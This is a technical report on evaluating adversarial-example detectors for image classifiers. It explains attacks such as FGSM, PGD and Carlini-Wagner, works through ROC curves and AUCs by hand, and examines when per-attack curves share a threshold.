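# Comparing detectors of adversarial examples with a separate ROC curve for each attack

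## Detector scores, thresholds and ROC curves

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. A detector of adversarial examples is a separate function that gives each input a score and flags the input as adversarial when the score exceeds a threshold. Many algorithms, known as attacks, produce adversarial examples, and a detector that catches examples from one attack may miss those from another. Researchers therefore usually test a detector against several attacks and draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each. They compare detectors by these curves or by the area under each curve.

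### An adversarial image

The standard illustration of an adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph that GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images into ImageNet categories, had labelled "panda". The network labelled the changed photograph "gibbon". The pattern had a magnitude of 0.007 on the network's scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and people cannot see the difference. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the picture with both labels.

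Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation for why such a small change matters, which holds even for a linear model. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and its weights have an average magnitude of m. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn, so the change in the sum grows with n even though each input changes by only ε. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum rises by 10.5.

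### Attacks

Most attacks on image classifiers can be described by a norm, a budget and an objective. The norm measures the size of the perturbation, which is the difference between the altered input and the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the usual choices: L0 counts the pixels that changed, L2 is the Euclidean distance between the two images, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Perturbations of equal size in one norm can differ greatly in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one grey-scale pixel from black to white gives L2 and L∞ distances of 1. Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each also gives an L2 distance of 1, but an L∞ distance of only 0.01.

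The budget, usually written ε, is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The objective is the quantity that the algorithm raises or lowers, most often the classifier's loss, which grows as the output moves away from the correct label. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) expressed the attacker's task as maximizing L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S, where x is the clean input, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, L the loss, and S the set of perturbations the attacker may add. The norm and the budget determine S, and they are part of the threat model, which defines what the attacker may know and change.

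Five attacks turn up again and again in comparisons of detectors:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step under the L∞ norm: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J), where ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
- BIM, the basic iterative method, repeats that step at a smaller size and clips each intermediate image so that it stays within ε of the original. It comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*.
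- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes repeated steps inside the budget but starts from a random point near the original, often with several restarts. Researchers run it under the L1, L2 and L∞ norms.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation together with a penalty that falls as the wrong class overtakes the others. It has versions for L0, L2 and L∞.
- DeepFool, from *DeepFool* (2015), replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, computes the smallest change that would alter the label, and repeats. It needs no fixed budget.

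FGSM, BIM and PGD try to raise the classifier's loss within a set limit on the perturbation, whereas DeepFool stops once the perturbation is just large enough to change the predicted class. The resulting images lie at different distances from the original and from the decision boundary, so there is no reason to expect a detector to give them similar scores.

The attacks also differ in strength, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their attacks succeeded on every image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that later work found that FGSM also underestimates worst-case vulnerability. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating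 defences.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered closely, without outliers. This is good evidence that PGD comes near the highest loss that gradient methods can reach. However, a high classifier loss does not make an image hard for a detector to flag.

An attack can also fail. Kurakin and colleagues warned that none of their methods guarantees a misclassification. When they ran FGSM on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the smallest perturbations halved the classifier's top-1 accuracy, so many attacked images still received the right label. A successful adversarial example is a perturbed input that the classifier gets wrong. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) compute detection rates from successful examples only.

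### Detectors

Aldahdooh and colleagues divide detectors by whether their designers used adversarial examples to build them. Three well-known detectors learn from such examples:

- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses the distances between an input and its neighbours in the network's hidden layers.
- KD-BU (kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty) combines an estimate of how densely the training data fill the region around the input with the variation in the classifier's output when random units drop out.
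- NSS (natural scene statistics) uses regularities in the pixel values of natural photographs, which perturbations disturb.

In each case a small classifier, which the designers train on clean and attacked inputs, turns these features into a score.

Other detectors need only clean data. Feature squeezing runs the classifier on the input and on a simplified copy that has fewer colour levels or has been smoothed. The score is the distance between the two predictions. MagNet passes the input through a network trained to reconstruct clean images. Its score is either the reconstruction error or the distance between the classifier's predictions on the input and on the reconstruction.

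Designers of clean-data detectors do not have to guess which attack will be used. Other detectors need at least one attack for training, and their scores may then work well on that attack but poorly on others.

### A ROC curve by hand

An evaluator needs only a detector's scores, however the detector computes them. Suppose a detector gives five clean inputs the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and gives five adversarial examples, all from one attack, the scores 0.35, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The evaluator counts false alarms on the five clean inputs, which form the clean set.

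Every threshold produces two rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that it flags. Start with a threshold of 0.95, above every score, and lower it past one score at a time:

| Threshold | Score just passed | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| 0.85 | 0.9, adversarial | 0/5 | 1/5 |
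| 0.75 | 0.8, adversarial | 0/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.65 | 0.7, adversarial | 0/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.55 | 0.6, clean | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| 0.45 | 0.5, adversarial | 1/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.375 | 0.4, clean | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.325 | 0.35, adversarial | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| 0.25 | 0.3, clean | 3/5 | 5/5 |
| 0.15 | 0.2, clean | 4/5 | 5/5 |
| 0.05 | 0.1, clean | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Each row of the table is an operating point, which consists of a threshold and the FPR and TPR it produces. The ROC curve joins these points in order, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis. The curve rises one step when the threshold passes the score of an adversarial example and moves one step to the right when the threshold passes the score of a clean input. Because all five adversarial examples came from one attack, this is an attack-specific ROC curve. A second attack would supply five new adversarial scores and therefore a new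 curve, even with the same detector and the same clean set.

The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC in some papers) summarizes all the rows in one number. Between an FPR of 0 and 0.2 the curve has a height of 0.6, which contributes 0.12. Between 0.2 and 0.4 its height is 0.8, which contributes 0.16. From 0.4 to 1 its height is 1, which contributes 0.6 and brings the total to 0.88.

Counting pairs gives the same AUC. Five adversarial examples and five clean inputs make 25 pairs. The adversarial example at 0.35 outscores three clean inputs, the one at 0.5 outscores four, and those at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 outscore all five. The adversarial example therefore has the higher score in 3 + 4 + 15 = 22 of the 25 pairs, and 22/25 = 0.88. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example outscores a randomly chosen clean input, with ties counting half. A detector that scores at random has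 an expected AUC of 0.5, and one that scores every adversarial example above every clean input has an AUC of 1.

The count depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring each score would change all ten numbers and the thresholds in the first column, but not the curve or the AUC.

### Why researchers adopted the ROC curve

In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) reported the AUC instead of accuracy because the AUC requires no choice of threshold. Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly, is simpler to report, but it depends on the threshold, and the right threshold depends on how a practitioner weighs missed attacks against false alarms.

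With the ten scores above, the detector classifies eight inputs correctly, an accuracy of 80%, at thresholds of 0.65, 0.45 and 0.325, but it makes different errors at each. At 0.65 it misses two adversarial examples and raises no false alarms. At 0.45 it misses one and raises one false alarm. At 0.325 it misses none and raises two false alarms. A service that must not turn away legitimate users would want the threshold of 0.65, while a service for which a single missed attack is a disaster would want 0.325.

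A companion paper, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), also by Hendrycks and Gimpel, adds an objection to accuracy as a measure. When one class is far more common than the other, a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing the common class. For example, with 990 clean inputs and 10 adversarial ones, a detector that gives every input the same score and never raises an alarm is 99% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

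This is a sound argument against reporting a single accuracy figure, but it is a weaker argument that practitioners need the AUC. Anyone who deploys a detector still has to pick a threshold, and the AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognized part of this problem and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, for cases in which the two classes differ greatly in frequency.

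Hendrycks and Gimpel's adversarial-image paper also gives an early example of a separate AUC for each attack. Its detector scores an image by the variance of its low-ranked principal components, the directions along which ordinary images vary little. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the AUC was 100.0% against FGSM and 92.8% against an iterative attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it was 100.0% and 92.4%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the perfect AUCs to FGSM's single large step, which moved the variance of every FGSM image more than ten standard deviations from the clean average. Iterative attacks take many small steps, and some of their images had scores in the clean range.

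### A table of AUCs

Most comparisons now cover several detectors and several attacks, and present the results in a table with a row for each detector, a column for each attack and an AUC in each cell. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) reports an unusually broad set of these results. Its classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, is old, so the numbers serve here to show what a comparison looks like. The table here gives AUCs in per cent for the part of the study in which attacks raise the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

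| Detector | L1 attacks | L2 attacks | L∞ attacks | Shifts and rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.4 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 88.5 |
| KD-BU | 70.0 | 71.6 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| LID | 69.6 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 |
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| MagNet | 49.8 | 52.3 | 79.2 | 79.9 |

The columns do not separate individual attacks. Each of the first three averages over several settings, and the L∞ column covers FGSM, BIM, PGD and others. Granese and colleagues trained NSS, KD-BU and LID on PGD examples under the L∞ norm, at one budget, and used them unchanged for every column. The attacks were not designed to evade the detectors, so the table does not show how well a detector works against an attacker who adapts to it.

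Feature squeezing leads by more than 20 points on the L1 attacks and comes last on shifts and rotations. MagNet does no better than chance on the L1 attacks and leads on the L∞ attacks. NSS is ahead of LID in two columns and behind it in the other two, with a gap of half a point in one of them. Someone choosing a detector to install, without knowing which attack it will face, needs to work out what these twenty numbers show about which detector is better.

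## When curves for different attacks share a threshold and when they do not

A detector in use cannot have a separate threshold for each attack, because choosing the right one would require knowing which attack produced each input. An ROC curve for a single attack covers every threshold but plots only the FPR and the TPR, so the plot alone doesn't show whether points on two curves share a threshold. Points at the same FPR do share one if the evaluator used the same scoring function and the same clean set for both curves.

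### One false-positive rate, one threshold

Let s(x) be the detector's score for an input x. FPR(t) is the share of clean inputs with s(x) > t, and TPR_a(t) is the share of adversarial examples from attack a with s(x) > t. The ROC curve for attack a is then

ROC_a(u) = TPR_a(FPR⁻¹(u)),

where u is a false-positive rate and FPR⁻¹(u) is the lowest threshold at which the FPR does not exceed u. To find the height of the curve at u = 0.05, the evaluator looks up the threshold that flags 5% of the clean set and counts the adversarial examples above it.

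TPR_a depends on the attack, but the threshold that gives a particular FPR depends only on the scoring function and the clean inputs. If both are the same for every attack, FPR⁻¹(0.05) is too, so a vertical line through the plot at 5% FPR crosses every curve at the same threshold. The TPRs along that line describe a single detector with a fixed threshold. The same is true at every other FPR, even if the paper doesn't report the thresholds.

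In a small sample, thresholds with the same FPR can have different TPRs. With the five clean and five adversarial scores from earlier, every threshold from 0.6 upwards has an FPR of zero, but the TPR falls from 3/5 to 0 as the threshold rises. Two evaluators who both report the TPR at an FPR of zero could therefore have used different thresholds. Taking the lowest such threshold, 0.6, removes the ambiguity. With thousands of clean inputs, the gaps between neighbouring scores are usually too small to matter, except at very low FPRs, where a handful of clean inputs determine the threshold.

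### An example with two attacks

Suppose a detector's scores on clean inputs follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its scores on examples from attack A follow N(3, 1), and its scores on examples from attack B follow N(1, 1). With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1), the rates are

FPR(t) = 1 − Φ(t), TPR_A(t) = Φ(3 − t), TPR_B(t) = Φ(1 − t).

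Substituting t = −Φ⁻¹(u) gives the two curves, ROC_A(u) = Φ(3 + Φ⁻¹(u)) and ROC_B(u) = Φ(1 + Φ⁻¹(u)). The AUC is the probability that an adversarial score exceeds a clean one. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983 for attack A and Φ(1/√2) = 0.760 for attack B.

| Threshold | FPR | TPR on attack A | TPR on attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 99.4% | 69.1% |
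| 1.5 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 30.9% |
| 1.645 | 5.0% | 91.2% | 25.9% |
| 2.326 | 1.0% | 75.0% | 9.2% |

An operator who accepts false alarms on 5% of clean inputs sets the threshold at 1.645. The detector then catches 91% of the examples from attack A and 26% of those from attack B.

### A common threshold that nobody would accept

Having no common threshold is different from having no threshold that is good enough, though people sometimes say the first when they mean the second. Suppose the operator wants an FPR of at most 5% and a TPR of at least 90% on each attack. Any threshold between 1.645 and 1.718 meets both requirements for attack A. For attack B, the TPR reaches 90% only when the threshold falls to −0.28, where the detector flags 61% of clean inputs. The two attacks share a threshold at every FPR, but no threshold meets the operator's requirements for both.

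If no threshold meets demands of this kind for every attack, the detector must fail on at least one attack considered alone. Lowering the threshold never reduces a TPR, so if any threshold with an FPR of at most 5% gives a TPR of at least 90% on some attack, the lowest threshold with an FPR of at most 5% does too. That threshold is 1.645 for every attack, so if each attack passes separately, they all pass together there. An evaluator who finds no acceptable threshold can therefore identify the attacks responsible by checking each curve at an FPR of 5%.

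This argument fails if the curves do not share a threshold, because every curve may then pass the 5% and 90% test even though no single detector does.

### Detectors refitted for each attack

When a detector learns from adversarial examples and the evaluator trains a new version for each attack, the FPR at a given threshold also depends on the attack, because each version scores the clean inputs differently. The point at 5% FPR on each curve then corresponds to a threshold on a different scoring function.

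LID is an example. For an input x and its k nearest neighbours in one layer of the network, the detector computes

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹,

where r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and r_k the distance to the farthest of the k. The estimate is large when most of the neighbours lie almost as far away as the farthest one, as happens in spaces of high dimension. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, took the test images that the classifier got right and used 80% of them to train the detector and 20% to test it. They made an adversarial copy and a noisy copy of each image, computed LID at every layer, and fitted a logistic regression that separates the adversarial copies from the other two kinds. On CIFAR-10 their network had 26 layers by their count, which gave the regression 26 inputs to weigh.

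Ma and colleagues repeated the fit for every attack. The adversarial copies in the training part and in the test part came from the same attack each time, and only the choice of k was common to all of them. Their CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attack | AUC, fitted to the same attack | AUC, fitted to FGM |
|---|---|---|
| FGM, a one-step gradient attack | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| BIM-a, which stops at the first misclassification | 82.5% | 82.3% |
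| BIM-b, which runs for a fixed number of steps | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| JSMA, which changes selected pixels | 95.9% | 89.9% |
| Opt, an optimization attack of the Carlini-Wagner type | 98.9% | 93.3% |

The middle column describes five detectors. Running all five and raising an alarm whenever any of them does would create a new detector with its own ROC curves. If each of the five has an FPR of 5%, the combination has an FPR between 5% and 25%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. The five published curves are not enough to calculate the exact figure.

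The last column comes closer to what one installed detector would do. But Ma and colleagues scaled the attack data in this test to fit the training data. If they computed the scaling separately for each attack, a threshold on the scaled scores would again mean something different in each row.

The Mahalanobis detector needs adversarial examples for a smaller part of its work. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, computed the mean of each class and a shared covariance matrix in every layer, using ordinary training images. The score for one layer is

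M(x) = max over classes c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

where f(x) is the layer's output, μ_c the mean for class c and Σ the covariance matrix. It is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean, measured relative to the spread of the training data. Up to this point no attack enters the calculation. A logistic regression then weights the layers, and Lee and colleagues trained it on 10% of the test images together with adversarial and noisy copies. They used the same images to tune a small amount of noise that the detector adds to its input.

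### Known and unknown attacks

Lee and colleagues compared the detectors on "known" attacks by training the regression on the same attack they then tested. For "unknown" attacks, they trained it only on FGSM examples and tested it on BIM, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW). Besides LID and the Mahalanobis detector, they included KD+PU, which is related to KD-BU and combines kernel density with the classifier's highest class probability. The table gives AUCs in per cent for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with the known-attack figure first.

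| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD+PU | 82.3 / 16.2 | 81.1 / 76.8 | 55.9 / 56.3 |
| LID | 96.3 / 95.4 | 88.5 / 71.9 | 82.2 / 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.6 / 98.9 | 91.6 / 78.1 | 95.8 / 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector loses less than a point on BIM and about two on CW, but more than 13 on DeepFool. Its class means and covariance matrices are the same in both tests, so the loss comes from the layer weights and the tuned noise, the only parts that depend on the attack.

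In this table the Mahalanobis detector leads under both procedures, but on other classifiers the order changes. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against DeepFool, LID beats the Mahalanobis detector by 85.1% to 83.4% when both are fitted to DeepFool, and loses by 70.9% to 83.4% when neither is. With a ResNet trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, KD+PU moves from last place to first against DeepFool. When the detectors are fitted to that attack, Mahalanobis scores 95.7%, LID 92.4% and KD+PU 89.7%. When they are not, the scores are 72.2%, 67.3% and 84.3%. These classifiers are long out of date, but the results show that the fitting procedure can change which detector ranks first.

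Granese and colleagues produced a similar loss with only a small change to the attacker's algorithm. In a toy problem, they drew 300 points in the plane from each of two normal distributions, trained a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, and attacked it with PGD. One version of PGD raised the cross-entropy loss, which pushed points into the other class's region. The other raised the Gini impurity, a measure of the classifier's uncertainty, which pushed points towards the boundary between the classes. The researchers then trained a support vector machine as the detector.

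| Objective used to train the detector | Accuracy on cross-entropy attacks | Accuracy on Gini attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71% | 62% |
| Gini impurity | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

Changing the objective at test time cut accuracy from 71% to 62% for one detector and from 87% to 63% for the other. The detector trained on both attacks uses one decision rule for all inputs and is about 5 and 7 points less accurate than the two specialised detectors. Refitting the detector for each attack would give accuracies of 71% and 87%, which don't reflect this shortfall.

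The attacks differed in perturbation size as well as objective. Granese and colleagues allowed the cross-entropy attack a perturbation of 1.2 and the Gini attack one of 5, so that each halved the classifier's accuracy. They held out only 180 natural examples, so gaps of a few percentage points could be chance. The larger drop, from 87% to 63%, is harder to explain by chance.

One way to restore a shared threshold is to fit the detector to clean data only. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina, in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, did this to LID and the Mahalanobis detector by replacing the logistic regression with a one-class support vector machine, which learns the region that clean inputs occupy. The competing detectors then had AUCs of 0.30 to 0.79, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 for the paper's own detector. The lack of attack data probably explains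 only part of those low AUCs, because Drenkow and colleagues also gave the competing detectors few clean examples and changed how those detectors combine the layers.

### Whether ML-LOO was refitted

Papers do not always make clear how many versions of a detector were fitted. *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives ROC curves for several attacks on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Its detector masks one pixel at a time and measures how the network's output and hidden units change. These changes tend to be more widely spread for adversarial images, and a logistic regression combines the spreads from different units into one score.

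Yang and colleagues appear to have trained a separate detector for each attack, though they do not say so outright. They generated 2,000 adversarial examples with each of six attacks and used 1,000 adversarial images, with their clean originals, for training. A single detector trained on all six attacks would have had 6,000 adversarial training images, so the count of 1,000 fits training on one attack at a time. They also report these results under the heading of known attacks.

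A further experiment makes this reading more likely and shows how much depends on it. Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on Carlini-Wagner examples alone and tested them on the other attacks. These are the results for FGSM:

| Detector | AUC, known attacks | AUC, trained on CW | TPR at 5% FPR, known attacks | TPR at 5% FPR, trained on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 0.673 | 0.673 | 20% | 20% |
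| LID | 0.972 | 0.610 | 82% | 17% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.730 | 16% | 22% |
| ML-LOO | 0.997 | 0.796 | 99% | 14% |

The FGSM curve clearly does not come from the detector trained on Carlini-Wagner examples. The published curves for ML-LOO, LID and the Mahalanobis detector therefore almost certainly come from versions refitted for each attack. KD+BU has identical results in both experiments, as expected if its fit did not change, and Yang and colleagues do not list it among the detectors that used the attack-specific training images.

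At 5% FPR, ML-LOO dropped from first place to last on FGSM when it had not been trained on that attack, though it still had the highest AUC. Refitting made almost no difference for some other attacks. On DeepFool, ML-LOO's AUC was 0.994 in the known-attack experiment and 0.992 after training on Carlini-Wagner examples. The PGD results do not allow the same comparison because the test images seem to have changed as well. KD+BU's AUC on PGD fell from 0.834 to 0.753, and the lower figure matches its result on a set of PGD examples with mixed perturbation sizes.

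A detector trained on the right attack can still be trained on the wrong settings for that attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a parameter that controls how confidently the classifier gives the wrong answer. LID had an AUC of 0.990 on Carlini-Wagner examples in the known-attack experiment. After Yang and colleagues trained it on examples of mixed confidence, its AUC on low-confidence examples was 0.445. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) had already reported in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that LID had trouble with varying confidence and was ineffective when the attacker makes the examples on a different network. Papers may therefore need to give the training and test settings for a column headed "CW".

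### Clean sets that change with the attack

Curves can also have different thresholds at the same FPR when the scoring function stays fixed but the clean inputs change. Suppose that in the two-attack example the evaluator measures false alarms for attack B on slightly noisy images, whose scores follow N(0.5, 1) instead of N(0, 1). The threshold for an FPR of 5% rises from 1.645 to 2.145, and the TPR on attack B falls from 26% to 13%, even though the detector and the attack are unchanged. The points at 5% FPR on curves A and B therefore no longer share a threshold.

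Ma and colleagues use a different clean set for each attack. Half of the inputs on which they count false alarms are noisy copies of clean images, with the amount of noise matched to the size of the attack's perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 perturbation was 2.74 for FGM and 0.37 for the optimization attack, so the noisy images in the FGM test carried about seven times as much noise. For JSMA, they instead set randomly chosen pixels to their minimum or maximum. Including noisy images makes sense because a detector should not mistake harmless noise for an attack. An evaluator who wants a common threshold can pool all the kinds of noise into one clean set and use it for every attack.

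The set of clean images can also change, less visibly, when the evaluator keeps clean and adversarial images in pairs. Drenkow and colleagues evaluated a pair only if the classifier got the clean image right and the adversarial one wrong. Under this rule, an image that withstands a weak attack drops out of the clean set for that attack but can stay in the sets for others. The effect could be large. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a DenseNet for SVHN still classified 56% of FGSM images correctly but fewer than 1% of BIM images. Filtering by pairs would keep at most 44% of the clean images for the FGSM curve and more than 95% for the BIM curve. If the images that are easy to attack also have unusual detector scores, the same FPR will correspond to different thresholds. The evaluator can avoid this by filtering only the adversarial examples and counting false alarms on the same clean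 images for every attack.

### Scores that reverse direction

An AUC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give adversarial examples lower scores than clean inputs. Ma and colleagues found an extreme case with a detector that uses only Bayesian uncertainty (BU), the half of KD-BU that measures variation in the classifier's output. Its AUC on BIM-b was 97.3% when they trained it on that attack and 2.65% when they trained it on FGM. The two figures add up to almost exactly 100%, as one would expect from a detector that uses a single quantity, because refitting it can do little except change whether high or low values count as suspicious.

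Ma and colleagues suggest that the number of steps is the cause. BIM-b continues for 50 steps, which probably takes the image far beyond the decision boundary, where the classifier's output varies even less than it does for a clean image. The scores of Lee and colleagues' KD+PU detector also reversed on this family of attacks. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC against BIM was 96.8% when the detector was trained on BIM and 3.1% when it was trained on FGSM.

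Curves for different attacks can still share a threshold when one of them is reversed, as long as the score stays the same for all attacks. The reversed curve then correctly shows that the detector misses nearly every example from that attack. The common threshold is lost when the evaluator reverses the score for that attack alone and reports an AUC of 97% instead of 3%, because the detector would then have to flag high scores from some attacks and low scores from others.

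An operator can build a detector that flags both very high and very low scores, but at the same FPR it catches fewer examples of attacks that raise the score. If the earlier example also includes an attack C with scores that follow N(−3, 1), a threshold of 1.645 catches practically none of attack C's examples. A rule that flags scores above 1.96 or below −1.96 also has an FPR of 5%, and it catches 85% of them. But its TPR falls from 91% to 85% on attack A and from 26% to 17% on attack B. To compare this detector with others, the evaluator should use the absolute value of the score for every attack and redraw all three curves.

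Some apparent reversals are only differences in convention. Lee and colleagues treat clean images as the positive class and give them high scores, so their "TNR at 95% TPR" is what other papers call the TPR at 5% FPR. Swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves the AUC unchanged, but doing only one of the two turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

### Thresholds tuned to each attack

Even with one scoring function and one clean set, an evaluator can lose the common threshold by choosing a separate operating point on each curve. This happens most easily when a paper reports the best accuracy over all thresholds. Lee and colleagues call this measure "detection accuracy", define it for equal numbers of the two classes, and describe it as threshold-independent. It needs no threshold as input, but calculating it selects a threshold separately for each test set.

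In the two-attack example, accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs is (1 − FPR + TPR)/2, which is highest when the threshold is halfway between the clean and adversarial means. The best threshold is 1.5 for attack A, with an accuracy of 93.3%, and 0.5 for attack B, with an accuracy of 69.1%. No single threshold is best for both, since accuracy on attack B falls to 62.1% at 1.5 and accuracy on attack A falls to 84.3% at 0.5. The false-alarm rate is 6.7% at 1.5 and 30.9% at 0.5.

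Tuning the threshold separately for each attack doesn't change the ROC curves, so readers can still use the curves to compare the attacks at one FPR, which they can't do with only a table of best accuracies. Printing the threshold beside every TPR would show that the thresholds differ. How the evaluator should choose a single threshold is a separate question.

### Why draw separate curves at all

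An evaluator could avoid much of this by pooling the adversarial examples from all attacks and drawing one curve with one scoring function. Every point on that curve would correspond to a threshold that an operator could use. But the curve would depend on how many examples came from each attack. If 90% of the adversarial examples come from attack A and 10% from attack B, the pooled AUC is 0.961 and the TPR at 5% FPR is 85%. With the proportions reversed, the AUC is 0.782 and the TPR is 32%. Nobody knows the right proportions in advance, and an attacker who learns that attack B usually evades detection will use it.

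Separate curves require no assumption about the mix of attacks, and they show which attack defeats the detector. If the curves share a scoring function and a clean set, readers can also use them to calculate the pooled curve for any mix they find plausible. When a share p of the adversarial examples comes from attack A and the rest from attack B, the height of the pooled curve at any FPR u is p · ROC_A(u) + (1 − p) · ROC_B(u). Readers can't recover the separate curves from the pooled one, because an AUC of 0.872 on an equal mix of A and B could mean 0.872 on both attacks, or a higher AUC on one and a lower AUC on the other.

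## Choosing the attacks and the inputs behind each curve

Even with one scoring function and one clean set for all attacks, the evaluator has to decide which attacks to run, how large the perturbations may be and which of the resulting images to count. These decisions can change an AUC by tens of points.

### The threat model

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) includes the attacker's goal in the threat model, along with what the attacker may know and change. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Most published curves use fixed attacks, in which the attacker knows the classifier but ignores the detector. Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to fixed attacks a bare minimum.

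The evaluator should define the threat model before choosing attacks, because it determines what a poor result means. If a designer claims to detect only L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, missing an L∞ attack may show that the detector has limited use, but it doesn't contradict the claim.

### Attacks that add information

BIM and PGD differ mainly in PGD's random starting point. Carlini and colleagues call them nearly identical and recommend running one of them alongside a different kind of attack. Papers also use the two names inconsistently. For example, *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti, 2021) uses "PGD" for an attack that starts from the original image, which this report calls BIM.

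Their results also show that a random start can make little difference. They tested four detectors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using FGSM with and without a random first step. For each detector, the two AUCs differed by at most 0.02 under both the L∞ and the L2 norm. Changing the norm had a much larger effect on some detectors. PuVAE, for example, had an AUC of 0.96 on the L∞ version of FGSM and 0.60 on the L2 version.

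BIM and PGD are the same kind of attack, so a table with a column for each covers fewer kinds of attack than it appears to, and any average over its columns gives that kind double weight. Testing a detector on BIM after training it on PGD also doesn't measure how well it detects unfamiliar attacks.

A more informative set would include a strong gradient attack for each norm in the threat model, an attack such as DeepFool that stops near the decision boundary, and an attack that uses no gradients, in case the classifier's gradients are misleading. It would also include attacks with different objectives. When Granese and colleagues ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 40, feature squeezing had an AUC of 99.0% when the attack raised the cross-entropy loss and 71.4% when it raised the Gini impurity.

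The evaluator also needs to check that each attack works. *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) re-examined DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. DEEPSEC's developers had reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on an MNIST classifier, but Carlini's implementation reached 66% on the same model. A larger budget should never make an attack less successful, yet one of DEEPSEC's MNIST attacks succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2.

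### Perturbation sizes

Some detectors work well only on large perturbations, as Granese and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ norm. The AUCs below are percentages for attacks that use the cross-entropy loss. Each AUC covers FGSM, BIM and PGD together, and an image counts as detected only if the detector flags every successful attack on it.

| Detector | ε = 0.03125 | ε = 0.0625 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
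|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 75.2 | 71.9 | 72.8 | 82.7 |
| MagNet | 60.0 | 76.8 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| LID | 55.5 | 76.7 | 88.4 | 90.3 |
| KD-BU | 52.8 | 67.1 | 84.4 | 77.4 |

MagNet has the best L∞ average in the first table of AUCs above, at 79.2%, but only because of its results on the larger perturbations. At a perturbation size of 0.03125, close to the 8/255 that Kalaria and colleagues call the most common choice for CIFAR-10, it trails feature squeezing by 15 points. NSS, which Granese and colleagues trained on perturbations of exactly this size, reaches 88.5%.

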